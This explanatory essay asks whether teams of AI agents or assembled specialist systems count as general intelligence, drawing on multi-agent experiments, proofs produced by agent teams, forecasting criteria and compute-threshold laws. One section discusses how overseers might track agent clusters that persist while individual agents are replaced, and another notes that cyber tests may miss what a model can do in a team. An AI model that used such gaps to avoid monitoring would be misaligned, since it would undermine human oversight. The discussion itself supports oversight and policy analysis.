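Astra played its games alone, but according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from about 10,000 AI agents, which found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years without stopping.

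The AGI Society was right to warn against crediting Astra, since a stronger internal model found the proof. But at least three candidates remain for what solved the problem.

One is the internal model. If the agents were copies of it, as OpenAI's account suggests, they may have worked separately until one of them succeeded. A large number of attempts can make an unreliable solver look reliable. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof by itself. The chance that at least one of 10,000 copies finds it is

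1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

In that case the ability belongs to the model, and the team only supplied more attempts. The result would still be remarkable, since most mathematicians had no chance of doing the same.

The team is a better candidate if the agents built on one another's results. One agent might have proved a lemma that another needed, while a third found that a promising approach was hopeless and saved the rest from trying it. No single agent would then have solved the problem. The number of agents and the length of the run do not show whether this happened. To find out, researchers would need to trace the steps of the final proof back to the agents that produced them, or give one copy the same problem and much more time.

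The third candidate is the company, OpenAI, which owned the processors, paid for the run and presumably chose the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the solution came from outside the company.

The proof is equally correct under all of these choices, but they support different claims. All of them support the claim that OpenAI's technology can now do important mathematics. Claiming that one model is a general intelligence requires evidence about that model. If the team is the system, one proof shows that the team is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not whether it can run an office or learn a card game.

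### A rule against cobbling systems together

Some people write the system's boundary into their definition of general AI. For example, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, requires the same system to pass four tests to count as "weakly general": a typed conversation with judges, a set of Winograd schemas (sentences with ambiguous pronouns), the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

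The system must also be unified. Under the rules it may "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that specialise in such tasks. A unified system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or describe its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialist systems presented as one, not to add introspection as a fifth test.

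This check catches the crudest bundles. If a company connected an Atari program to a chatbot that knew nothing about the game, the chatbot could not say why the player had just jumped over a skull. But if the company gave the chatbot a record of every move and the Atari program's calculations, which would be easy to do, the chatbot would give a fluent and even accurate explanation, although the system was still made of specialists. The check can also wrongly rule out a general intelligence, since many people play games well but can't explain how.

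A better sign of unity would be whether what the system learns in one task changes what it does in another, which depends more on how much its parts share than on how many there are. The office assistant fails this test if its invoice reader learns to treat a certain kind of total as unreliable and its spreadsheet model doesn't. One network trained on all the tasks might pass, even if it kept its notes in a separate file.

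The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the probability fell between September 2026 and November 2029. The median had moved from 14 October 2026 in October 2025 to 23 June 2028 by June 2026, before moving earlier again.

The forecasts partly concern whether anyone will satisfy the rules, not just whether anyone could, so the delay does not measure what AI cannot do. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News, and models have improved enormously since then. Somebody still has to put one system through all four tests under the stated conditions and announce the result, and few laboratories have much reason to bother with a 1984 video game.

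### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

The Metaculus rule excludes most collectives of specialists from the start. Tomašev and colleagues instead look for general ability in a network with no clear boundary. Their main sign of it is that a group routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, and does so across enough cognitive domains. They don't say how many domains would be enough.

They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Their monitoring software would also search for stable clusters, called "intelligence cores". Such a cluster might deserve to be called a system even if nobody had designed or named it.

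Finding a stable cluster is harder with software than with people, because owners can delete and restart an agent, or copy it, and agents can create sub-agents and proxies. Suppose 12 agents regularly work together on patent disputes, and within a week their owners replace nine of them with newer versions. An overseer who tracked individual agents would think the cluster had broken up, while one who tracked which roles communicate with each other would see that it was still there. Tomašev and colleagues accept that current methods, developed for human social networks, would need to account for this.

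The phrase "no member can solve alone" also requires a decision about what counts as part of each member. If one agent in the financial-report team could do the whole job if it had the others' tools, the group has combined permissions more than skills. Similarly, a task that takes one agent a month and 30 agents a day is beyond a single member only if it is due in less than a month.

Taken literally, the criterion allows a network to stop being a patchwork AGI by becoming more capable. Suppose one agent in a network that meets the criterion is upgraded and can now do everything the group does. The network no longer does anything that its members cannot do alone, so it no longer qualifies. That is acceptable if the aim is to explain where general ability comes from, but overseers who care about danger should keep watching the network.

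### When people are among the parts

Tomašev and colleagues admit that letting a network hire people arguably makes the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, because almost any system could reach general ability if it included a capable person. They therefore count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in their weaker sense, only if the people's jobs are narrow or physical and the agents stay in charge.

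Some cases are easy to judge. A network that plans the purchase of a warehouse and pays a notary to witness a signature has done the difficult part itself. If the network instead asks a property lawyer which warehouse to buy, how to negotiate and what to do if the seller withdraws, the lawyer is supplying the general intelligence.

Many real requests would fall between these. "Is this contract safe to sign?" sounds narrow and takes one word to answer, but a good lawyer might consider the buyer's finances, the seller's reputation and a recent court decision before saying no. The size of a request is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on outside judgement. A practical test is to replace the lawyer with someone who answers only the literal question and see how much worse the network does.

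People also contribute before the work begins, as the Duke team did when it designed its harness. Tomašev and colleagues' conditions cover people who help during a task, and Chollet's rule covers those who prepared for it. An assessment of a collective should apply both, because otherwise a company could remove every person from the running system and still rely on people who had anticipated each request.

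### Three boundaries for the office assistant

The narrowest boundary for the invented office assistant includes only a single component. The invoice reader is certainly not a general intelligence, and neither are the other 39 specialists. The only serious candidate is the orchestrator, which may well be a general intelligence on its own if it can learn an unfamiliar card game from the rules, but not if it can only divide requests and pass them on.

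A wider boundary takes in the whole product that customers buy, including all 40 specialists, the orchestrator, the notes and the software that connects them. This system can do things that no single specialist can, such as handle the whole request about the Lisbon supplier. But office work alone does not cover enough domains for a patchwork AGI, and Metaculus would probably reject the assistant as a set of specialised sub-systems. It could enter ARC-AGI-3 under Chollet's rule, because nobody built it for those games, but it would almost certainly do badly, because its specialists are fixed and its orchestrator only passes on requests. The product is a capable collective but, on the evidence of its office work, not a general intelligence. That judgement would change if it coped with a wide range of tasks that its makers had never considered.

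The widest boundary also includes the company's staff. Suppose customers start asking for help with customs forms, and the engineers train a 41st specialist within two weeks. After several months of such additions, the assistant would seem able to learn almost anything. The system inside this boundary is generally intelligent, but so is any firm with competent employees, and some of the intelligence is human. If the company later automated the engineers' work, the product itself would have a much stronger claim to general intelligence. A customer could check whether that had happened by giving the assistant an unfamiliar kind of task while the engineers were off work.

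## Whether assembling components produces generality

A company can make its office assistant handle more kinds of request by adding specialist agents, but this doesn't show whether the assistant can handle requests that nobody planned for. Some people expect a large enough collection of components to handle these too, while others expect it to cover only what its makers foresaw. Experiments could settle this, but most researchers have tested the simpler question of whether several agents do better than one.

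### One agent against several

A team of agents can beat a single agent merely by using more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ruled this out by giving both the same total budget, along with the same tools and instructions. They ran 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In each configuration they used either one agent or one of four kinds of team:

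- In an *independent* team, the members work alone and software joins their answers together.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the members debate as equals.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams. On the financial tasks, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%.

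| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
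| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from how well the work divides. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about its regulators and a third studies its operations. But one agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three short steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although they could all already see the inventory. The team then used up its budget on messages.

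Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, and that the drawbacks of coordination were greatest when a task involved many tools. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. It is better at predicting which kind of team will perform best, and was correct for 87% of the configurations they had held back, compared with 20% for random guessing.

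They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Cemri and colleagues had already identified 14 kinds of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Kim and colleagues sort these into three groups: unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking. These problems mean that a collective can be much less capable than the sum of its members' abilities. They don't prove that a collective cannot be intelligent, because human organisations have all of them too.

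These experiments compared a model with teams of its own copies, not with narrow specialists, but they are still relevant to the office assistant. No single way of organising a team was best for every kind of task, and sometimes it was best not to use a team. A collective that took on any task would have to recognise which kind it was facing, which is another reason to think its orchestrator would need broad understanding.

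### What has changed with stronger models

The newest models in the main tests were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The 45% ceiling, at least, no longer seems to hold everywhere. R&D World (2026) lists results for BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. The stronger model gained more from working as a team, which eliminated about 44% of Mythos 5's failures and 27% of Opus 4.8's. These results don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because the teams may have used more computing than the single agents and because a web search is easy to divide.

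Combining what its members know is a harder test for a team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had some information of its own, and the right choice became clear only when they pooled it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

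This is the same problem as in the invented financial report, where one agent knew about an acquisition and another calculated the growth rate without it. The groups had all the facts they needed, and each member could have drawn the right conclusion from them, but most groups failed because their members did not mention the decisive facts or did not insist on them. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models, so this weakness may be temporary, but its groups still did worse than one well-informed agent.

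Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. It made little difference whether the researchers assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or let the agents organise themselves. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and unplayable speeds. Better coordination evidently did not give the agents a sense of what makes a game enjoyable.

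Teams did better at looking for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Separate agents, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient, so most of the team's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look.

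The agents in Anthropic's experiment also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. These agents were broadly capable to begin with and specialised because it helped with the work. The office assistant, by contrast, starts with specialists and would have to become broad.

Adding agents can also make each one use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its tests on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams. This result doesn't show how capable the teams were, and the best team size probably depends on the job.

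Training could make collectives better at coordinating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions to coordinate them. A team trained this way would be more like a brain, whose parts learn together, and harder to describe as an assembly of separate components.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

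Far larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but the first complete proof that a computer could check came in September 2026, when dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they used about six billion output tokens.

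The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics that breaks each statement into smaller ones, records how they connect, and shows agents which ones are ready to work on. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer the work. One lead agent directed 999 helpers, each in its own isolated environment. They had ordinary programming tools, the proof checker Lean, a shared store of code and a database where they could claim tasks and leave notes. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first attempt and produced a proof one-seventh as long. If every agent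 worked throughout, the team did 28,700 hours of work, which would take one agent more than three years without a break.

This is good evidence that general tools can replace a platform designed for the task. A database for claiming work and sharing notes would be just as useful for planning a conference. Such a harness contains no knowledge of the problem, so it counts as part of the system under the rule François Chollet suggested for ARC-AGI-3.

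However, the improvement over September does not measure the effect of adding agents, because the second team also used a newer model and had material to work from. Anthropic gave it definitions, a one-sentence outline of the route, 59 intermediate statements to aim for, and 47 results that the earlier team had proved. Much of the difficult planning was therefore done before the lead agent assigned its first task.

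The work also suited a team unusually well because it divides into thousands of pieces and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Most jobs have no check this reliable. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we can learn nothing about mathematics from September's proof but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

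Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It cost about $20,000 and can build the core of the Linux operating system. Google (2026) says that teams running Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. In both cases, the agents could find many of their own mistakes because software has tests and mathematics has proofs. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, a comparison with a single agent would help show how much working in teams contributed.

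*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) records every message between coding agents, and every time an agent reads or changes a file, as a link in a network. Its data come from 1,902 runs with teams of different sizes and structures. Similar records from the Fermat project could show whether its agents built on one another's ideas or mostly worked through a list.

### The theoretical case for specialists

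Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that well-organised systems of agents must eventually beat a single model. Their paper has no experiments. They assume that real work consists of *K* different kinds of task, each fairly simple, and make two main arguments.

They call one of these the "average trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable number. Reading invoices works best when the number is 0, and drafting letters works best when it is 2. If the error is the square of the distance from the best value, the best setting for a model that does both jobs equally often is 1, which gives an error of 1 on each. Two specialists could be set to 0 and 2 and have no error.

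With one more adjustable number, the model in the example could use 0 for invoices and 2 for letters. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and can usually tell an invoice from a letter. Liao and colleagues' other argument assumes a model with practically unlimited capacity, which could avoid the trap in the same way. Tasks do conflict in training, but the trap is not inevitable.

Their other argument concerns the amount of training data. It relies on the idea of dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Let *D* be the dimension of all the tasks together, *d* the dimension of the most complicated single task, and *ε* the error that the designers will accept. Leaving out constants, the number of examples needed is

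single model: (1/*ε*)^*D*

*K* specialists: *K*^*d* × (1/*ε*)^*d*

Suppose there are 40 specialists, *D* is 20, *d* is 4 and the acceptable error is 0.1. The single model needs 10²⁰ examples, while the specialists need about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, or four billion times fewer.

Almost all of this advantage comes from assuming that the single model cannot learn how the tasks are structured. It would then have to learn about every possible combination of features, including the vast majority that never occur in any task. But a collection of 40 simple kinds of task is still simple, and a model that learned this structure would need far fewer than 10²⁰ examples. Large language models seem to exploit such patterns very well, or they could not have become as broad as they are.

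The advantage also depends on the tasks having little in common. Liao and colleagues allow for overlap by multiplying the difference *D* − *d* by 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is the share of structure the tasks have in common. They conclude that specialists keep an advantage unless the overlap is complete. That is true if the acceptable error is small enough, but not in the example above. There, by their formula, the single model needs fewer examples once the overlap exceeds about 60%, and at 90% the specialists need about 64,000 times as many as the single model.

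This matters for generality because finding what different problems have in common is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. For example, a lesson about unreliable totals is useful for both invoices and forecasts. The theory's case for separate specialists is strongest when problems share no such lessons.

Specialists also need a router to send each request to the right one. Liao and colleagues show that a router's errors increase with the number of specialists. If the router is a neural network, their estimated bound on its error rate doubles when the number of specialists goes from 40 to 160, unless the router gets four times as many training examples. A wrong choice also does more harm when the specialists are narrower. They therefore expect that adding specialists beyond some ideal number would make the system worse.

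The router can only choose among the *K* kinds of task it already has, so a new kind of request has no correct destination, and the theory does not cover it. Even if every step of the proof were right, Liao and colleagues would have shown only that specialists are an efficient way to cover known tasks, not that a fixed set of them can handle unknown ones.

Liao and colleagues extend the argument to networks in which agents pass results to one another. Errors can grow along the way, so they sensibly recommend adding critics after long chains of work and votes or checks before important decisions. They acknowledge that teams often fail, but blame poor design. That may often be the reason, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can say that any team that loses to a single agent, as all four designs did in the Minecraft tests, was badly designed.

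Liao and colleagues make a better point when they cite the success of *mixture of experts* as evidence that specialisation works. In this method, which many large models already use, part of the network sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller, specialised sub-networks. But the sub-networks train together and share the rest of the model, so what one part learns can help the others. The office assistant's specialists were trained separately and have no such connection.

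### Slips and gaps

Checking helps a collective only with certain kinds of failure. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the system does each one correctly 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the whole job without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Now suppose that another agent checks every step and repairs nine mistakes in ten. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success becomes

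0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This advantage of having several agents can turn an unreliable system into a useful one. But the checker has to notice mistakes that the worker missed, which is difficult if both run on the same model. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots for half of all mistakes and repairs nine in ten of the rest, the chance of success is only about 76%.

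Missing skills are a different problem. Suppose that 3% of office requests fall outside every specialist's competence, and that a job consists of 30 requests. The chance that the specialists can handle all of them is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%

Most jobs will therefore include at least one request that no specialist can handle. If unusual requests tend to cluster, more jobs will have none, but the others will have several. A checker can report that an answer is wrong, but it cannot correct the answer unless it has the missing skill.

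The company could raise 40% to 95% by adding specialists, but it would have to reduce the uncovered share from 3% to about 0.17%. If each new specialist covered a tenth of whatever was still missing, this would take 28 more specialists. One component that could learn an unfamiliar task from a short explanation might help as much as all 28.

Even a single model can perform unevenly. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Few people could solve even one of the mathematics problems, while office staff handle ordinary workflows every day. If uneven performance ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out Astra as well as collectives. Comparing Astra's 41.4% with human performance, though, would require knowing how well office staff do on the same test. OpenAI has since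 released GPT-6.2, so the gap between the two scores may now be smaller.

The low score could mean that Astra lacks the necessary skills or that it makes occasional slips in long jobs. If each workflow took 50 steps, a system that got 98.25% of the steps right would complete only about 41% of the workflows. A checker that repaired nine mistakes in ten would raise this to about 92%, but it would hardly help if the failures came from missing skills. Running the test with and without a checker would therefore be a good way to find out what assembling agents can contribute.

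### Do groups have a general ability of their own?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, often called *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgments.

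Groups that did well on some tasks tended to do well on others. In the first of the two studies, one factor accounted for 43% of the differences in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

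Other psychologists have disputed both the factor and its explanation. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the evidence and doubted that a general factor explains much of how groups perform on most tasks. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

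Even if Woolley and Riedl are right, the factor is weak evidence that the office assistant is general, because it describes differences between human groups whose members are already generally intelligent. It does suggest that organisation can affect a group's performance across many tasks, and a defender of collectives would hope to find the same effect in AI.

There seems to be no equivalent study of AI groups, but Kim and colleagues' results offer a hint. More capable models did better overall, however the team was organised, while the benefit of each kind of organisation varied enormously between tasks. For example, centralised teams did best in finance but worst at command-line work. These results seem closer to Bates and Gupta's account than to Woolley's, although Kim and colleagues compared a few designs rather than measuring differences between many groups.

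*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) presents a way to test whether AI agents are acting as a team or working separately. It uses information theory to look for patterns in the group's behaviour that its members do not explain separately. In Riedl's experiments, agents played a guessing game without being able to talk to one another. They coordinated best when each had its own personality and was told to think about what the others might do. The test can show that agents are acting as a team, but not that the team has general ability, because it might be good at only one game.

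### Results that would favour each side

To test whether assembly produces generality, researchers could freeze the office assistant and give it 200 tasks of kinds its makers never considered. They would then replace its orchestrator with a simple program that only matches requests to specialists, and repeat the test. Finally, they would test the original orchestrator with ordinary tools but no specialists. All three versions would get the same computing budget.

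If the version with the simple program did well on most of the new tasks, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. Neither the program nor any specialist would be general, so the breadth would have to come from how the parts worked together. If only the versions with the original orchestrator did well, the breadth could not be attributed to combining narrow skills. If all three versions failed, the assistant would have only the coverage its makers gave it.

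Researchers could also watch what happens when the company adds a 41st specialist, say one that handles customs forms. If the assistant improves only at customs forms, its coverage has grown by one subject. If it also gets better at insurance claims and visa applications, which nobody trained it for, the parts are sharing something useful. Repeated gains of this kind would be the best evidence that generality can be assembled, especially if the gains grew as the company added more specialists.

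## Rules that count models, computing power and companies

Researchers have not yet shown whether a fixed set of specialists can amount to a general intelligence, but lawmakers have already passed rules for powerful AI. The EU AI Act and the main AI laws of California and New York neither define AGI nor attach any duty to it, although some newer measures, including a US bill on superintelligence and an executive order of September 2026, do use such words. The strictest rules for powerful AI in the EU and state laws apply to any model whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer can easily check whether a model passes this threshold, because it knows roughly how many processors it used and for how long. But the threshold applies to each model separately, and the hypothetical office assistant has 40 models.

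### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

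Providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* have heavier duties. They must also test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks it poses to the public, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, based on criteria that include how autonomous it is, which tools it can use, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

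In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on where these categories begin. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that exceeds this threshold but does only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most fine-tuning takes far less. Adding a harness takes no training, so it doesn't count as a modification under this rule, even if it changes a score as much as the provider adapter changed Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

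The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, mostly concerns systems. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Commission's original proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, but it would have had the Commission's AI Office supervise any system whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside it. A single supervisor could then have examined the model and the product together.

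### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by its developer. Anyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

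The law adds duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using frontier models internally. These summaries are useful for judging teams of agents, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model for months before selling access to any of them.

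New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended law uses the same thresholds as California's, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The revenue test in both states only exempts smaller companies from some duties. It cannot make the laws apply to a high-revenue company that has never trained a frontier model.

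### A secret test of one skill

The federal government has chosen to measure cyber capability instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition has no computing threshold, so a small model that is very good at breaking into networks could qualify.

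Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets the standard. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the president has no power to enforce such restrictions, and calls the developers "voluntold".

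Testing capabilities is better than counting operations if the worry is what AI can do. But the order refers throughout to an "AI model", and a test's result may depend on how many agents the NSA runs and how it connects them. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a team that could choose where to look found many flaws that separate agents running the same model missed. Testers who run one agent on an assigned piece of code could badly underestimate what the same model can do in a team. Since the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA tests teams.

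### Forty models below both lines

Suppose that the company behind the office assistant trained each of its 40 specialists from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the orchestrator is ordinary code. The total is

40 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Each model used computing power equal to half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's, so none crosses either threshold. But together the models used 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's.

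In the EU, the company would still have some duties for individual models. The specialist that drafts letters used 50 times the computing power threshold in the Commission's guidelines and generates text, so it may well be a general-purpose model. The invoice reader is probably too narrow. The company would also be the provider of the assembled product, which counts as an AI system. It would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and it would have more duties if it offered the product for a high-risk use. It would not have to assess what the 40 models could do together, because that duty applies only to models classified as having systemic risk, and a system cannot be classified that way.

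The Act defines a *general-purpose AI system* as one based on a general-purpose AI model. An assistant that combined 40 narrow models would therefore not qualify, even if it could do any office job. A performance definition of AGI, by contrast, would classify the assistant by what it could do.

The Commission might be able to avoid this outcome. The Act never defines "AI model" on its own, so officials could argue that 40 networks that always ship together are a single model. The argument would be strong for a mixture-of-experts network, whose parts train together, but much weaker for specialist networks that the company trained separately and connected with ordinary code.

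In California and New York, nobody would owe frontier duties for the assistant. A company with $50 billion in revenue would not be a frontier developer if it had only these 40 models, although a start-up with no revenue would qualify with one model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the larger company also trained a frontier model for another purpose, little would change, because its duties would concern that model and not the assistant.

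The June order would also require nothing of anyone. The company could volunteer its specialist models for testing, but the NSA is unlikely to consider a model that reads invoices very capable.

The example is deliberately extreme, and the laws apply differently in two more realistic ones. In the first, the company buys access to a leading model and uses it as the orchestrator. The model's developer has duties under all three laws once they are in force. The EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk also calls for testing with tools and scaffolding like those users are likely to add. But the developer cannot test 40 specialists it has never seen, and the company that knows about them has no duty to test the combination.

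In the second, the company makes its specialists by fine-tuning one base model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each specialist takes another 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5% of the original, so all 40 together take as much computing as the base model did. But under the guidelines, each specialist seems to be counted separately. None comes near a third of the original, so the company does not become the provider of any of them.

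Teams made of copies of one model cause fewer problems for these laws. If the model is above the threshold, its developer has legal duties whether one copy is running or 10,000. But the laws don't count the computing power used to run the copies, so they treat a small experiment the same as a run as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### A better measure of the model

Compute thresholds can also miss capable single models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that frontier laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the way to more advanced AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Better algorithms also allow more capable models to stay below a fixed threshold.

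In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of its cost. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The usual figure is its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

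Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is about 0.77. It would be 0 if the model had given each of them a probability of 100%.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would reach about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

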